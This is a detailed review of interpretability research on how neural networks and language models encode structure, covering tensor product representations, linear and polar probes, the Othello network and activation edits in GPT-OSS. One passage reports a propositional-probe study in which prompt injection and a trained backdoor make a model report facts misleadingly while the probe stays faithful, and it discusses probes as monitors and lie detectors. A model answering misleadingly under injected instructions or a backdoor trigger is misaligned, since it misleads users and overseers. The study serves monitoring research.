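McCoy and colleagues applied the test to the trained networks and compared the scores with a generous baseline. When some pairs in a list are hidden, even a code without shared parts might reveal which letters and places are left over. The baseline is therefore the chance of guessing how to match them, which is one in six for three hidden pairs and one in 24 for four. As the number of hidden pairs grew, the average score stayed well above this baseline for every combination of network and task except the ordinary transformer on interleaving,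 though the runs differed widely in some cases.

These scores depended partly on how McCoy and colleagues fitted the TPR. They added a penalty that pushes DISCOVER to leave unneeded entries of its letter and role vectors at zero. In preliminary tests with two hidden pairs, this raised accuracy on interleaving from 54% to 97% for the bottleneck transformer and from 70% to 88% for the recurrent network. The penalty did not change the networks' code, so the lower scores came from the fit. Failure on hidden pairs is therefore only weak evidence that a network lacks shared parts, whereas success is strong evidence that it has them.

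### What a fitted list leaves open

The researcher has to supply the roles. There are few plausible candidates for a list of letters but a great many for a page of ordinary prose. In 2020 Paul Soulos and colleagues, including McCoy, used a version of the method that learns the roles. McCoy and colleagues chose not to use it because they wanted to study how networks represent structure without also having to work out which structure.

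A rich set of roles can also fit a network that uses a simpler code. If a network tracked positions only from the left, DISCOVER could still fit it perfectly by giving one vector to every bidirectional role with no letters before it, another to every role with one letter before it, and so on. The 99.98% score therefore doesn't show that the reversing network tracks positions from both ends. Finding the simplest adequate scheme would require merging or removing roles until the score dropped.

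A fit also doesn't explain how a network produces its vectors. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather without studying how feathers grow. The encoder may never multiply a letter vector by a role vector, even if the vectors it produces look as though it did.

Finally, the letters in a list have positions, but none of them is a subject or a predicate, so a list lacks the structure of a sentence. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce binding, which a language of thought needs, in networks whose tasks did not require them to represent anything sentence-like.

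An earlier study, *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023), examined the parts of a network instead of its vectors. It tested whether a network that has learned a two-part rule contains a separate piece for each part of the rule. In one task, the network saw four images, each with two shapes, and had to pick the odd one out. In three of the images, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could solve the task with one detector for *inside* and another for *touching*, or with a single template for the combination.

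Lepori and colleagues searched for a subset of the trained network's weights that could judge *inside* but not *touching* when all the other weights were switched off. They then removed that subset from the full network to see whether it could still judge *touching* but no longer *inside*. They ran similar tests on a small language model, using rules such as subject-verb agreement. Many of the networks contained separable pieces, though most did not divide perfectly. The language models divided more consistently if they had first been trained on general text.

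The removal test is the more convincing half of the evidence. Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, so the search might partly create the detector it finds, but that less easily explains why removing those weights spares the other ability. Still, *inside* and *touching* are conditions joined by "and", with no roles to fill, and swapping them changes nothing. The study therefore does not address the difference between "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats".

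### The Othello network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, turning over any line of the opponent's discs that they trap. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a transformer to predict legal moves from a list of the moves so far. The training included neither the rules nor a description of the board. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), the network has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers, and it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It is a popular test case because a short program can work out the true board after any sequence of moves, so researchers can check a probe's output against the exact answer.

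Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were right only 76–79% of the time, while nonlinear probes, which are small networks themselves, reached 88–98%. The nonlinear result is ambiguous because, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the probe itself might have computed the board.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg solved the problem by changing the labels from *black* and *white* to *mine* (the player about to move) and *yours* (the opponent). Linear probes then worked very well.

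A simplified case shows why the labels matter. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Another is 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when the pair is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). A linear probe's scores for the two black cases add up to twice its bias, because the weights cancel, and so do its scores for the two white cases. It therefore can't score above zero on both black cases and below zero on both white ones, even though the two numbers determine the disc's color. A probe for *mine* needs only the first number. The early linear probes did badly because they were trained to predict color instead of whose disc it was.

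Later checks make it unlikely that the probes succeed for some trivial reason. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculates how much of the board one could predict without tracking which discs turn over. The linear probe is 99% accurate, which closes 92% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) deletes the directions used by the probe from the activations and trains a new probe on what is left. The new probe is 33% accurate, the same as guessing among three labels, so the network seems to have no second linear copy of the board.

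### Linear directions as projections

A complete set of linear probes for Othello has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. The probes don't specify any relationship between these directions. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) asked whether the directions share parts, treating squares as roles and the labels, which they call colours, as fillers.

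Their TPR probe learns a vector **r** for each square, a vector **f** for each colour, and a linear map that turns an activation into a binding table **B**. The score for a given colour on a given square is

**r**ᵀ **B** **f**,

which multiplies each cell of the table by the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The colour with the highest score is the probe's answer. With 52 numbers for each square and two for each colour, the probe was 99% accurate, and had only about 58% as many adjustable numbers as the linear probes.

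Linear probes can be recovered from this probe. The table depends linearly on the activation, so for a fixed square and colour the calculation reduces to one weight for each of the activation's 512 numbers. Lee and colleagues compared these weights with those of linear probes trained separately. When the square vectors had 64 entries, the two sets of weights pointed in almost the same direction. This means little, because 64 entries leave enough room to store the linear probes in rearranged form. The directions were still very similar with 56 entries, where simple rearrangement is impossible.

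Lee and colleagues therefore suggest that linear directions may be projections of something more structured, roughly as a shadow is a projection of a solid object. The direction for *D4 is mine* would combine a vector for D4 with a vector for *mine*. It would share the D4 vector with the direction for *D4 is yours* and the *mine* vector with the direction for *E5 is mine*. Someone who had found only one of these directions could easily mistake it for one of the network's basic concepts, and a list of all 192 would not show which ones were related. The same may be true of a probe for *cats* as the subject of a sentence, and of many directions in language models that researchers have given a single label.

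The TPR probe's accuracy would be weaker evidence that the Othello network's directions have shared parts if any method of compression worked as well. Lee and colleagues tried a standard one, which keeps only the most important dimensions of the linear probes. It was 85% accurate at the same size as the TPR probe, and had to be 50% larger to reach 99%.

Lee and colleagues also made an artificial code by giving every combination of square and colour its own random vector and adding up the 64 vectors for each board. This is the same design as the encoder with memorised pairs that McCoy and colleagues built, and it has no separate parts for squares and colours. A TPR probe was 99% accurate on this code too, so the probe's accuracy on the Othello network can't show that the network has such parts. It would be better to train the probe on some combinations of square and colour and test it on the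 rest.

The arrangement of the square vectors is more informative. The network's input consists of names for moves, which don't indicate which squares are adjacent. Yet Lee and colleagues found that about 60% of the vectors closest to each square's vector belonged to squares that touch it on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares accounted for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the artificial code. The way discs tend to be distributed in real games therefore explains some of the pattern, but clearly not all of it.

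Editing the activations gave inconclusive results. Lee and colleagues changed the colour of a square, or emptied it, and checked whether the network's predicted moves became the legal ones for the altered board. The predictions had almost no errors, even when the edits changed several squares at once. However, the researchers searched for the best edit strength for each test position, and edits along the ordinary linear directions did just as well. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network computes tensor products or keeps squares and colours apart, only that its linear directions can be factored in this way.

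Even if the network binds colours to squares, the result looks more like a map than a sentence. Each square has a state, but nothing acts as a logical operator or combines simple statements into complex ones. A TPR can describe a structured picture of the world as well as it can describe a thought with a subject and a predicate, so finding one does not show that a network has a language of thought.

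### Order stored as size

Linear probes could easily read the Othello board once researchers had the right labels, but they cannot read some codes whatever the labels are. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports such a code in recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. In the smallest networks, a symbol had roughly the same direction wherever it occurred, and the size of its vector indicated its position. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion" representations because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

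Suppose *cats* is (1, 0) and *dogs* is (0, 1), and the network multiplies the first word by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The code for "cats dogs cats" is

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

To read it, the network finds the larger number, which is the first, and writes *cats*. It then subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0.01, 0.1). Now the second number is larger, so it writes *dogs* and subtracts (0, 0.1). This leaves (0.01, 0), so it writes *cats* again.

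A linear probe can read the first word, because the first number is at least 1 if the word is *cats* and at most 0.11 if it is *dogs*. But it can't read the second word, because no threshold separates the first number's possible values for *cats* (0.1, 0.11, 1.1 and 1.11) from those for *dogs* (0, 0.01, 1 and 1.01). The second number adds no information, because the two numbers always add up to 1.11. In effect, the first number is a decimal numeral with a 1 wherever the word is *cats*, and reading its middle digit requires accounting for the digit before it.

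Csordás and colleagues compared three explanations by editing the networks' vectors and checking whether the output changed as predicted. In the first, each position has its own set of directions, as a linear probe would require. In the second, each pair of neighbouring symbols has its own set. The third is the onion. The table shows the share of edits that succeeded in networks of different sizes.

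| Numbers in the vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Directions for each neighbouring pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Only the onion explains the two smallest networks. They probably use it because they lack room for a separate direction for each combination of symbol and position. With 30 symbols and nine positions, that would take 270 directions in a vector of 48 or 64 numbers. The onion edits also worked on the largest networks, which do have separate directions for each position, so a successful onion edit is not enough to show that a network uses an onion.

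For the networks with 64 numbers, neither a linear probe nor a nonlinear probe designed to read all the positions at once could decode the sequence. A probe that decoded and removed one symbol at a time was about 98% accurate. A more powerful probe can therefore still fail if its method of reading doesn't suit the code.

An onion is still a kind of TPR, in which each symbol is a filler and each role is a scale such as 0.1. Because each role in the example is a single number, the roles are far from linearly independent, and exact unbinding is impossible. This may explain how Zhang and McCoy could fit a TPR to small recurrent networks whose contents linear probes only partly recovered.

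Csordás and colleagues studied only one type of recurrent network, and an onion is convenient only for reading items in a fixed order. They did not look for onions in transformers, but they suspect that large language models might use them, because these models have to fit an enormous number of features into comparatively small vectors.

Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, tested the idea on words instead of random symbols. They studied another type of recurrent network, which Daniel Dager and colleagues had trained to repeat 30,000 English words sound by sound. Later sounds again had smaller vectors, but the vector for a given sound also turned steadily as its position changed, so the same sound's vectors in distant positions pointed in almost unrelated directions. The researchers call this pattern a spiral.

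They tested the spiral by replacing one sound in the network's vector, for instance to turn "ant" into "ast". When the intended result was not a real word, spiral edits worked 72% of the time and onion edits 63%. The difference came mostly from the fourth sound onwards, where the sizes are too similar to distinguish positions well. Swapping a separate set of directions for each position worked 0% of the time when the intended result was not a real word and 10% when it was.

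The edits also worked better when the new sequence resembled English. The success rate for the spiral rose from 72% to 87% when Momeni and colleagues excluded edits that produced a run of three sounds found in none of the training words. One would expect something like this from a nondigital code, where the success of a swap would depend on what is being swapped. A more mundane explanation is that, when an edit is slightly inaccurate, the decoder may be more likely to produce the intended word if that word is made of familiar pieces.

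Momeni and colleagues looked for the same pattern in people, using electrodes already implanted in the brains of epilepsy patients. As the patients listened to sentences, the change in activity from one sound to the next shrank towards the end of a word. Later sounds are usually easier to predict, which also weakens the brain's response, but the decline remained when Momeni and colleagues compared sounds of similar predictability. A graded quantity in the auditory cortex thus carries information about order, although the recordings don't show whether the rest of the brain uses it. The recordings had too few repetitions of the same sounds to test for the rotation.

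## Decoding studies of language models

A network trained to reverse lists has to represent letters and their order, but the structure needed to predict the next word is much less obvious. Researchers studying a language model therefore have to decide beforehand what structure to look for and how vectors might encode it. Decoding studies read the activations without changing them. They can show that information about a structure is present, and sometimes how it is laid out, but not that the model uses it.

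### Grammar as distance and direction

Linguists often draw the grammar of a sentence as a dependency tree, a set of links between words. In "cats chase dogs", one link joins *cats* to *chase* as its subject and another joins *dogs* to *chase* as its object, so *cats* and *dogs* are two links apart. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning published the structural probe, which looks for these path lengths in the distances between the words' activations. The probe takes the difference between two words' activations, *hᵢ* and *hⱼ*, and multiplies it by a matrix *B*. Training adjusts *B* until the squared length of the result,

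‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²,

is as close as possible to the number of links between the two words.

The probe squares the length because squared distances can fit any tree exactly, provided every link has length 1 and lies at right angles to all the others. For example, if *B* maps *chase* to (0, 0), *cats* to (1, 0) and *dogs* to (0, 1), the squared distance from *chase* to either noun is 1, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between the nouns is 2.

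"Dogs chase cats" has the same path lengths, so the structural probe can't distinguish the two sentences. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues added direction in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024). They trained their polar probe so that links of the same type point the same way and links of different types lie at right angles. In the example, the subject would always be at (1, 0) from its verb and the object at (0, 1), so "Dogs chase cats" would have *dogs* in the first position and *cats* in the second.

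A TPR encodes a whole structure in one vector, whereas this code spreads it over the vectors of all the words. Here a role is the step from one word's vector to another's. Roles are independent of their fillers if the step for each role, such as *subject*, is the same whatever the words are. A model could use both codes.

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the polar probe on English web texts in which people had marked every link by hand. They then tested whether two links of the same type point in more similar directions than two links of different types. This was true 95% of the time with the polar probe and 74% with the structural probe. The polar probe did less well on full parses. At the best layer, it found the right link, label and direction 60.6% of the time in Mistral-7B, 62.9% in Llama-2-7b and 70.2% in BERT-large.

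BERT-large did best even though it is by far the smallest of the three models, perhaps because information in it flows in both directions. In the other two, the vector at *cats* is fixed before the model processes *chase*, so only the vectors at later words can adjust to take up the right positions.

These trees seem to conflict with Klein's argument that the vectors at different positions support at most a single order, like a list. Klein could reply that a format depends on the operations a system performs, and that a probe measures distances without showing that the model uses them.

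### What else a syntactic probe might detect

One check on such results is to apply the same method to an untrained network. Alain and Bengio's probes gained accuracy even from an untrained one. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking activations into interpretable features, found features that looked about as interpretable in transformers with random weights as in trained ones. The polar probe passes this check because it scored 50%, which is chance, on a language model with random weights.

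But beating a random network shows only that training gave the activations something the probe can use, which might not be grammar. The directions between raw activations scored 80% without any probe, better than the structural probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues think this is because the vectors for nouns cluster together, as do those for verbs. The direction from a noun to a verb then differs from the direction from "the" to a noun, whether or not the model represents how the words are linked. A random network lacks these clusters as well as grammar, so it is too weak a baseline. A better baseline would be a polar probe trained on vectors that contain only each word's class and position. Word class alone could not separate subjects from objects, because both are usually nouns linked to verbs, but in English position usually does.

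In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested how far both probes depend on position. They generated 80,000 sentences in which they could vary one feature at a time. When they added adverbs between the subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy by about 40 percentage points. In a sentence like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tended to link both *keys* and *cabinet* to the verb. It made this mistake more often when the two nouns agreed in number. In ordinary text, the probes were no better than raw activations at finding the most deeply nested links.

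The probes may fail on long links because their training data consisted largely of links between neighbouring words. The cause may also be the language models, or the assumption that a linear map can recover the tree. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, so a probe's failure on a long link is weak evidence that the model no longer represents the subject.

How predictable the words were made almost no difference. If the code is nondigital, one might expect the grammar in the activations to depend on content, and this result is slight evidence against that. But an earlier study by Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell found that syntactic probes generalise poorly to "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep English grammar but replace the content words with invented ones. Unlike invented words, unexpected real words still have a familiar word class and familiar uses. The probes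 may rely on these cues, or the models may need them to work out the grammar.

The researchers turn distances into a parse with an algorithm that joins all the words using the shortest possible total length of links. The algorithm produces a tree from any set of distances, including random ones, so the tree shape of the output is not evidence, and only agreement with the trees that people drew counts.

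Dependency trees also link words in pairs, so they have no unit for *chase dogs*. A language of thought needs a subject and a predicate, and *chase dogs* is a predicate. Even a probe that recovered every link would therefore not show whether the model treats *chase dogs* as a constituent. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that researchers could use the same method to probe for grammars that have such units.

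### Relations described in a text

*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) applied the polar probe, previously used for grammar, to meaning. The model read short descriptions such as "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt", and the probe had to recover the layout. Other descriptions covered the order of numerical variables, who follows or helps whom, family trees and metro maps.

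Related things tend to be mentioned close together, which had biased the results of the syntactic probes. To avoid this bias, the researchers shuffled the statements, ended each text with a question listing all the names in a fixed order, such as "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?", and read the activations there. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the probe's distances and the true ones peaked at about 0.8. For the type of relation, the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.7. Both correlations were near zero in a model with random weights.

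Names can still provide clues to family relations, which is probably why the probe did fairly well on types of relation even in early layers. A name like *James*, for example, indicates that its bearer is a father and not a mother. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, suggest a general remedy for correlated properties. They start from an explicit causal model of how the text came about and test whether the language model represents the causal model's hidden variables. This works well for artificial texts, such as their descriptions of movement on a grid, but nobody has an exact causal model of ordinary prose.

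The polar code also can't represent every structure exactly. In a flat space, two steps lead to the same place in either order. If *mother* were one step and *father* another, a person's mother's father would be at the same point as their father's mother, although these are different people. Metro maps cause a different problem, because two stations can be close together on the map but many stops apart. Diego-Simón and colleagues included both kinds of structure to see whether the code might still hold within small neighbourhoods.

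The results suggest limits on how freely the code combines its parts. Adding just two entities cut the score for the type of relation by more than half for metro maps and for who does what to whom. Rewording the relations lowered the scores only a little. Unfamiliar names lowered them considerably, though they remained well above chance. If the roles were fully independent of their fillers, new names should not matter. However, the probe was trained on only 13 names and might have come to rely on them, so the dependence on familiar names may come from the probe rather than the model.

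### From words to propositions

Earlier work probes for whole statements. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used texts about beakers whose contents change. The probe used the same language model to turn a candidate statement, such as one about the amount and colour of the second beaker's contents, into a vector. It compared this vector with the activations where the text first described that beaker, then chose the best-matching state from all the possible ones. Because the probe chooses exactly one state for each beaker, it can't put a beaker in two states at once, so the consistency of its answers is not evidence about the model.

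*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a probe meant to translate activations into simple logical statements. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", it should output WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). The probe first identifies names and attributes from the activations at individual words. It then solves the binding problem by comparing the words in a "binding subspace", a small part of the activation space in which a name resembles its own attribute and not somebody else's.

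In an invented example with two numbers for each word, *Greg* is (1, 0.1), *nurse* is (0.9, 0), *Laura* is (0, 1) and *physicist* is (0.1, 0.8). Multiplying the matching entries of two words and adding the products gives 0.9 for *Greg* and *nurse* but 0.18 for *Greg* and *physicist*, so the probe pairs Greg with nursing. The same calculation gives 0.8 for *Laura* and *physicist*, and 0 for *Laura* and *nurse*.

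This kind of binding is like putting matching stickers on things that belong together. It is enough to link Greg to his job because one is a person and the other an occupation. But if *cats*, *chase* and *dogs* all had the same sticker, the stickers would not show who was chasing whom. Recovering pairings is therefore weaker evidence of sentence-like structure than recovering which noun is the subject and which is the object when the two could trade places.

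The probe is also limited to a fixed set of predicates and properties. If the set contains "works as" but not "used to work as", the probe's output must either misstate or omit "Greg was a nurse until last year". The researchers supply the logical form of the output, while the activations determine which words appear in it and how they are paired.

Although they trained it on simple templates, Feng and colleagues found that the probe generalised to the same information rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish. They also studied three situations in which a language model's answers don't match the text:

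- A prompt injection, where part of the input instructs the model to answer misleadingly.
- A backdoor, where earlier training has taught the model to misbehave when it meets a certain trigger.
- Gender bias, where stereotypes distort the model's answers.

In all three, the probe's statements remained faithful to the text, but the model's answers did not. Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often represent the described world correctly but report it incorrectly.

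A more modest explanation is that the model keeps a record of what it has read. If information flows only forwards, an instruction that comes after "Greg is a nurse" can't change the vectors at those words, so a probe that reads them would stay faithful whatever the model went on to do. Under either explanation, the probe could be useful for monitoring because it shows that the model had the right information, but it doesn't show that the model believed it.

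Keeping a record of statements is also easier than tracking a changing world. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts in which objects move between seven boxes. Probes trained on the final token of the text did not find a consistent record of every box's contents, even in Llama-3.1-70B, one of the larger open models. The model may collect the relevant facts only when a question requires them.

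The scores in that study could even overstate what the probes detected. If a text mentions 21 objects, three in each box, probes that predict "not present" for every object in a given box are right about 18 of the 21, or 86%, without detecting anything.

### Reading a sentence from its full stop

McCoy and colleagues asked how much of a sentence a single activation contains. They chose the activation at the full stop because that is the first position at which a left-to-right model has processed every word. They studied seven language models, including GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-2-XL, at five layers from the first to the last. The texts were lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and longer ones such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer".

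For each model, layer and type of text, they trained a separate six-layer transformer to reproduce the text from the activation at the full stop. Only a word-for-word match counted as correct. These decoders were perfect on simple sentences, including those not in the training data. Lucky guesses can't explain this accuracy, since 80 nouns and 16 verbs give 102,400 possible simple sentences. Accuracy was typically above 85% for lists and above 50% for longer sentences.

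To find out how the activations encode the words, McCoy and colleagues fitted TPRs with DISCOVER, as they had for the list networks, and gave the fitted vectors to the same decoders. For the longer sentences, they compared two main sets of roles, linear and syntactic. The linear roles were the bidirectional ones from the list experiments. A syntactic role gives a word's place in the dependency tree, so the role of *sailor* in the example above is subject of the clause introduced by *after*.

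Linear roles consistently fitted much better. The activation at the full stop seems to encode the order of the words more than the sentence's grammatical structure. This fits Klein's claim that transformers support lists but not trees, though Klein's argument was not about single vectors. Activations at other positions may hold more syntax. When McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS a grammatical task, such as turning a sentence into the passive, and fitted the activations at every word, roles based on grammar did better than linear ones.

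The full stop's code has reusable parts. McCoy and colleagues repeated their test with hidden combinations on lists and on pairs of simple clauses, and the fit again did far better than the baseline. So the transcript is made of separate words and positions but, like a list of letters, it has no subject or predicate.

### When the decoder does the work

A six-layer transformer decoder can compute information that is not explicit in the activations it reads. McCoy and colleagues trained further decoders to output the grammatical structure of the sentence, with brackets around each phrase, instead of the sentence itself. Linear roles still gave the best fit. One explanation they offer is that the activations hold the words in order and the decoder has learned to parse them, in which case the correct brackets would come from the decoder and not from the language model.

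In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this problem with a control task. The researcher assigns each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, such as class 7 for *cats* and class 2 for *dogs*, and trains a probe to predict the labels. Since the labels have nothing to do with language, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe has high accuracy but low selectivity, its accuracy may come from its own capacity to learn.

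Checking a probe's selectivity as well as its accuracy can change a conclusion. Hewitt and Liang found that probes for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model, were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but much more selective on the second. Researchers who looked only at accuracy would have picked the first layer, which was the wrong choice or at least a doubtful one.

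Researchers could run a similar check on the bracketing decoders by training one to bracket words purely by position, for instance by pairing each word with the next. If a decoder learned these meaningless brackets as easily as the real ones, success with real grammar would show only that the activation holds the words in order.

### Why idealised vectors decode better

For the longer sentences, the fitted vectors often worked better than the activations they were meant to imitate. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder reproduced 71% of sentences from the model's activations and 96% from the fitted vectors, although it had trained only on the activations.

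McCoy and colleagues consider this some of their most direct evidence for limitivism, the view that networks approach symbol systems without quite reaching them. They interpret this to mean that the activations have an imperfect TPR structure, and that the decoder learns to rely on that structure and so does better when given a perfect version.

However, DISCOVER builds each fitted vector from the words of the sentence, so the vector can encode a word that the language model's activation leaves out. Suppose the activation records the sixth word in only seven sentences out of ten, by adding a vector **v**. A fit that minimises the average error can't distinguish these seven from the other three, so it adds 0.7**v** to all ten. If the decoder recognises the word whenever it finds more than half of **v**, it succeeds on seven of the model's vectors and on all ten fitted ones.

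The improvement could also come from removing information unrelated to the sentence's words. At a full stop, a language model predicts how the next sentence begins, so its activation presumably contains information for that prediction. This information would be noise for the decoder, and the fit would average most of it out. In that case, the model might contain an exact symbolic code alongside other information, which an implementationalist could accept.

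On all three explanations, the decoder depends on a code made of words and positions, and the result is good evidence for that. The explanations differ over what the model's vectors lack. To test them, researchers could use other probes to try to recover the missing words in the sentences that the decoder gets wrong. Success would suggest that the words are there in a distorted or obscured form, while repeated failure would suggest that the model had lost them. But even a distorted code would support limitivism only if the distortions affected what the language model does, and the researchers measured only the behaviour of a decoder they had built.

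### Truth and the word "not"

Negation offers a way to look for logical operators in activations. If a probe detects whether a model treats a statement as true, inserting *not* into the statement should reverse the probe's output. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) examined two such probes. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained one on statements labelled true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues built the other without labels, by searching for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1.

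Levinstein and Herrmann found that both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. Probes trained on plain statements did badly on negated ones. They also argued that the methods would probably fail even if language models had beliefs. For example, properties other than truth satisfy the condition used by Burns and colleagues, since whether most people would accept a statement usually reverses under negation too. The condition also builds the logic of *not* into the probe, so the probe's consistency can't show that the model has any such logic.

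A decoder's failure on negated statements doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of negation, either. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues reported that the activations of several language models contain two directions related to truth. One separates true from false for both affirmative and negative statements, while the other reverses when the statement is negative. The table gives an idealised version with one number for each direction.

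| Statement | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |

The two numbers are always equal for plain statements, so a probe trained only on those can fit the labels using either number or a mix of both. If it gives the first a weight of 0.3 and the second a weight of 0.7, it correctly scores true plain statements 1 and false ones −1. But it scores the true statement "Paris is not in Spain" −0.4 and the false statement "Paris is not in France" 0.4, so it gets both wrong. Training on plain and negated statements together fixes this, because only the first number then predicts the labels.

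In the table, the second number is the truth value the statement would have without *not*. A model with both numbers has the truth value before and after negation, so some part of it does what *not* does, at least for simple statements. This falls short of a symbol for *not*, for the reason Piccinini gave about *or*. A more demanding test would use sentences like "It is not true that Paris is not in France". An operator that works on any statement would apply twice and make the result true again, whereas a model that had only learned to reverse familiar facts might reverse the value only once.

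A model's training gives it no basis for classifying many statements as true or false, such as claims about an invented town. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) replaces the usual two-label probe with one that adds a third label, *neither*. A two-label probe must label such a claim *true* or *false*, and that label may reverse under negation only because the probe has no third option. With three labels, negation should swap *true* and *false* and leave *neither* unchanged.

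## Interventions on language models

### Testing whether a model uses what a probe finds

Suppose an activation contains three numbers. The first and third are both 1 when the subject of a sentence is *cats* and −1 when it is *dogs*, and the second is always 0. To answer a question about the subject, the next layer doubles the second number, adds the third and ignores the first. It outputs *cats* if the total is positive and *dogs* if the total is negative. A probe could identify the subject perfectly from the first number, although nothing later in the network depends on it.

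When the subject is *cats*, the activation is (1, 0, 1) and the total is 1. Intervening to change the first number to −1 leaves the total at 1, so the answer stays the same. Changing the third number to −1 makes the total −1, and the network answers *dogs*.

Researchers mostly choose the new values in one of two ways. In patching, they run the network on another text and copy some or all of an activation from that run into the original run. Constituent surgery, which Paul Soulos and colleagues introduced in 2020, subtracts one fitted vector and adds another, as in the edits to the letter lists.

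### Replacing GPT-OSS's activations

The full-stop study did not show whether language models use the codes it found, because the researchers read those codes with their own decoders. McCoy and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-OSS-20b, produce the answers itself on six tasks that people have traditionally explained in terms of symbols.

| Task | Simple example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
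| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
| Running code | Put Q at the front of the list S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The spy helped the poet. | The spy helps the poet. |
| Question | The spy would help the poet. | Would the spy help the poet? |

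GPT-OSS was right 76% of the time on syllogisms, 94% on passives and more than 96% on the other four tasks.

McCoy and colleagues fitted a separate TPR to each of GPT-OSS's 25 layers. They then overwrote the activations with these TPRs at every layer and every input token, except in the opening instructions and examples, which were the same in every prompt. The model generated its answer one token at a time, drawing on the new activations through attention, so all its information about the particular sum or sentence came from the TPRs.

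In all six tasks, the roles that fitted best assumed that the activation at each token holds that token and all the earlier ones. Each role combined the stored word's position with the position of the token that stores it. In "The tall poet helped the spy", for example, *tall* has one role in the activation at *poet* and another in the activation at *spy*. Roles that put only one word in each activation fitted less well, so the activations seem to combine information about several words.

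With the best roles, GPT-OSS did almost as well on the TPRs as on its own activations. The largest loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. For syllogisms, the task-specific scheme did better than a scheme based on word order despite having fewer roles (1,772 versus 1,956), so the number of roles does not fully explain the good fit.

The researchers assigned the roles using their own knowledge of each task, so some of the role structure may come from them rather than from the model. The fitting procedure limits this risk because it adjusts the TPRs to match GPT-OSS's activations, and giving two roles different vectors improves the match only if the activations reflect the difference between the roles. The fitted TPRs could still represent the roles more cleanly than the model does, as may have happened in the full-stop study. Because the researchers overwrote every layer, the experiment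 does not show how GPT-OSS determines which word is the subject.

### Moving an adjective

McCoy and colleagues also edited single parts of GPT-OSS's activations, as they had with the letter lists. In one example, GPT-OSS's task was to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense, and the edit moved *polite* from the object to the subject in four steps.

1. GPT-OSS processes the original sentence, and the researchers record its activations.
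2. They subtract the fitted vector for *polite* as an adjective describing the object.
3. They add the fitted vector for *polite* as an adjective describing the subject.
4. They make the corresponding changes at every layer and at every other token where the fitted code predicts a difference.

The words in the prompt stay in place, but if the edit works, GPT-OSS writes "The polite economists stop the tourists". Such edits worked 98% of the time.

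McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on 100 examples each, and the edits worked 90.3% of the time on average. In −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the 3 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits like this worked 97.8% of the time. Changing which function a piece of code called worked 95% of the time. Moving a whole relative clause, such as "who helped the doctor", worked 95.8% of the time, even though the model also had to change a verb in its answer from singular to plural. An edit that only shuffled the words of the output would have left that verb singular.

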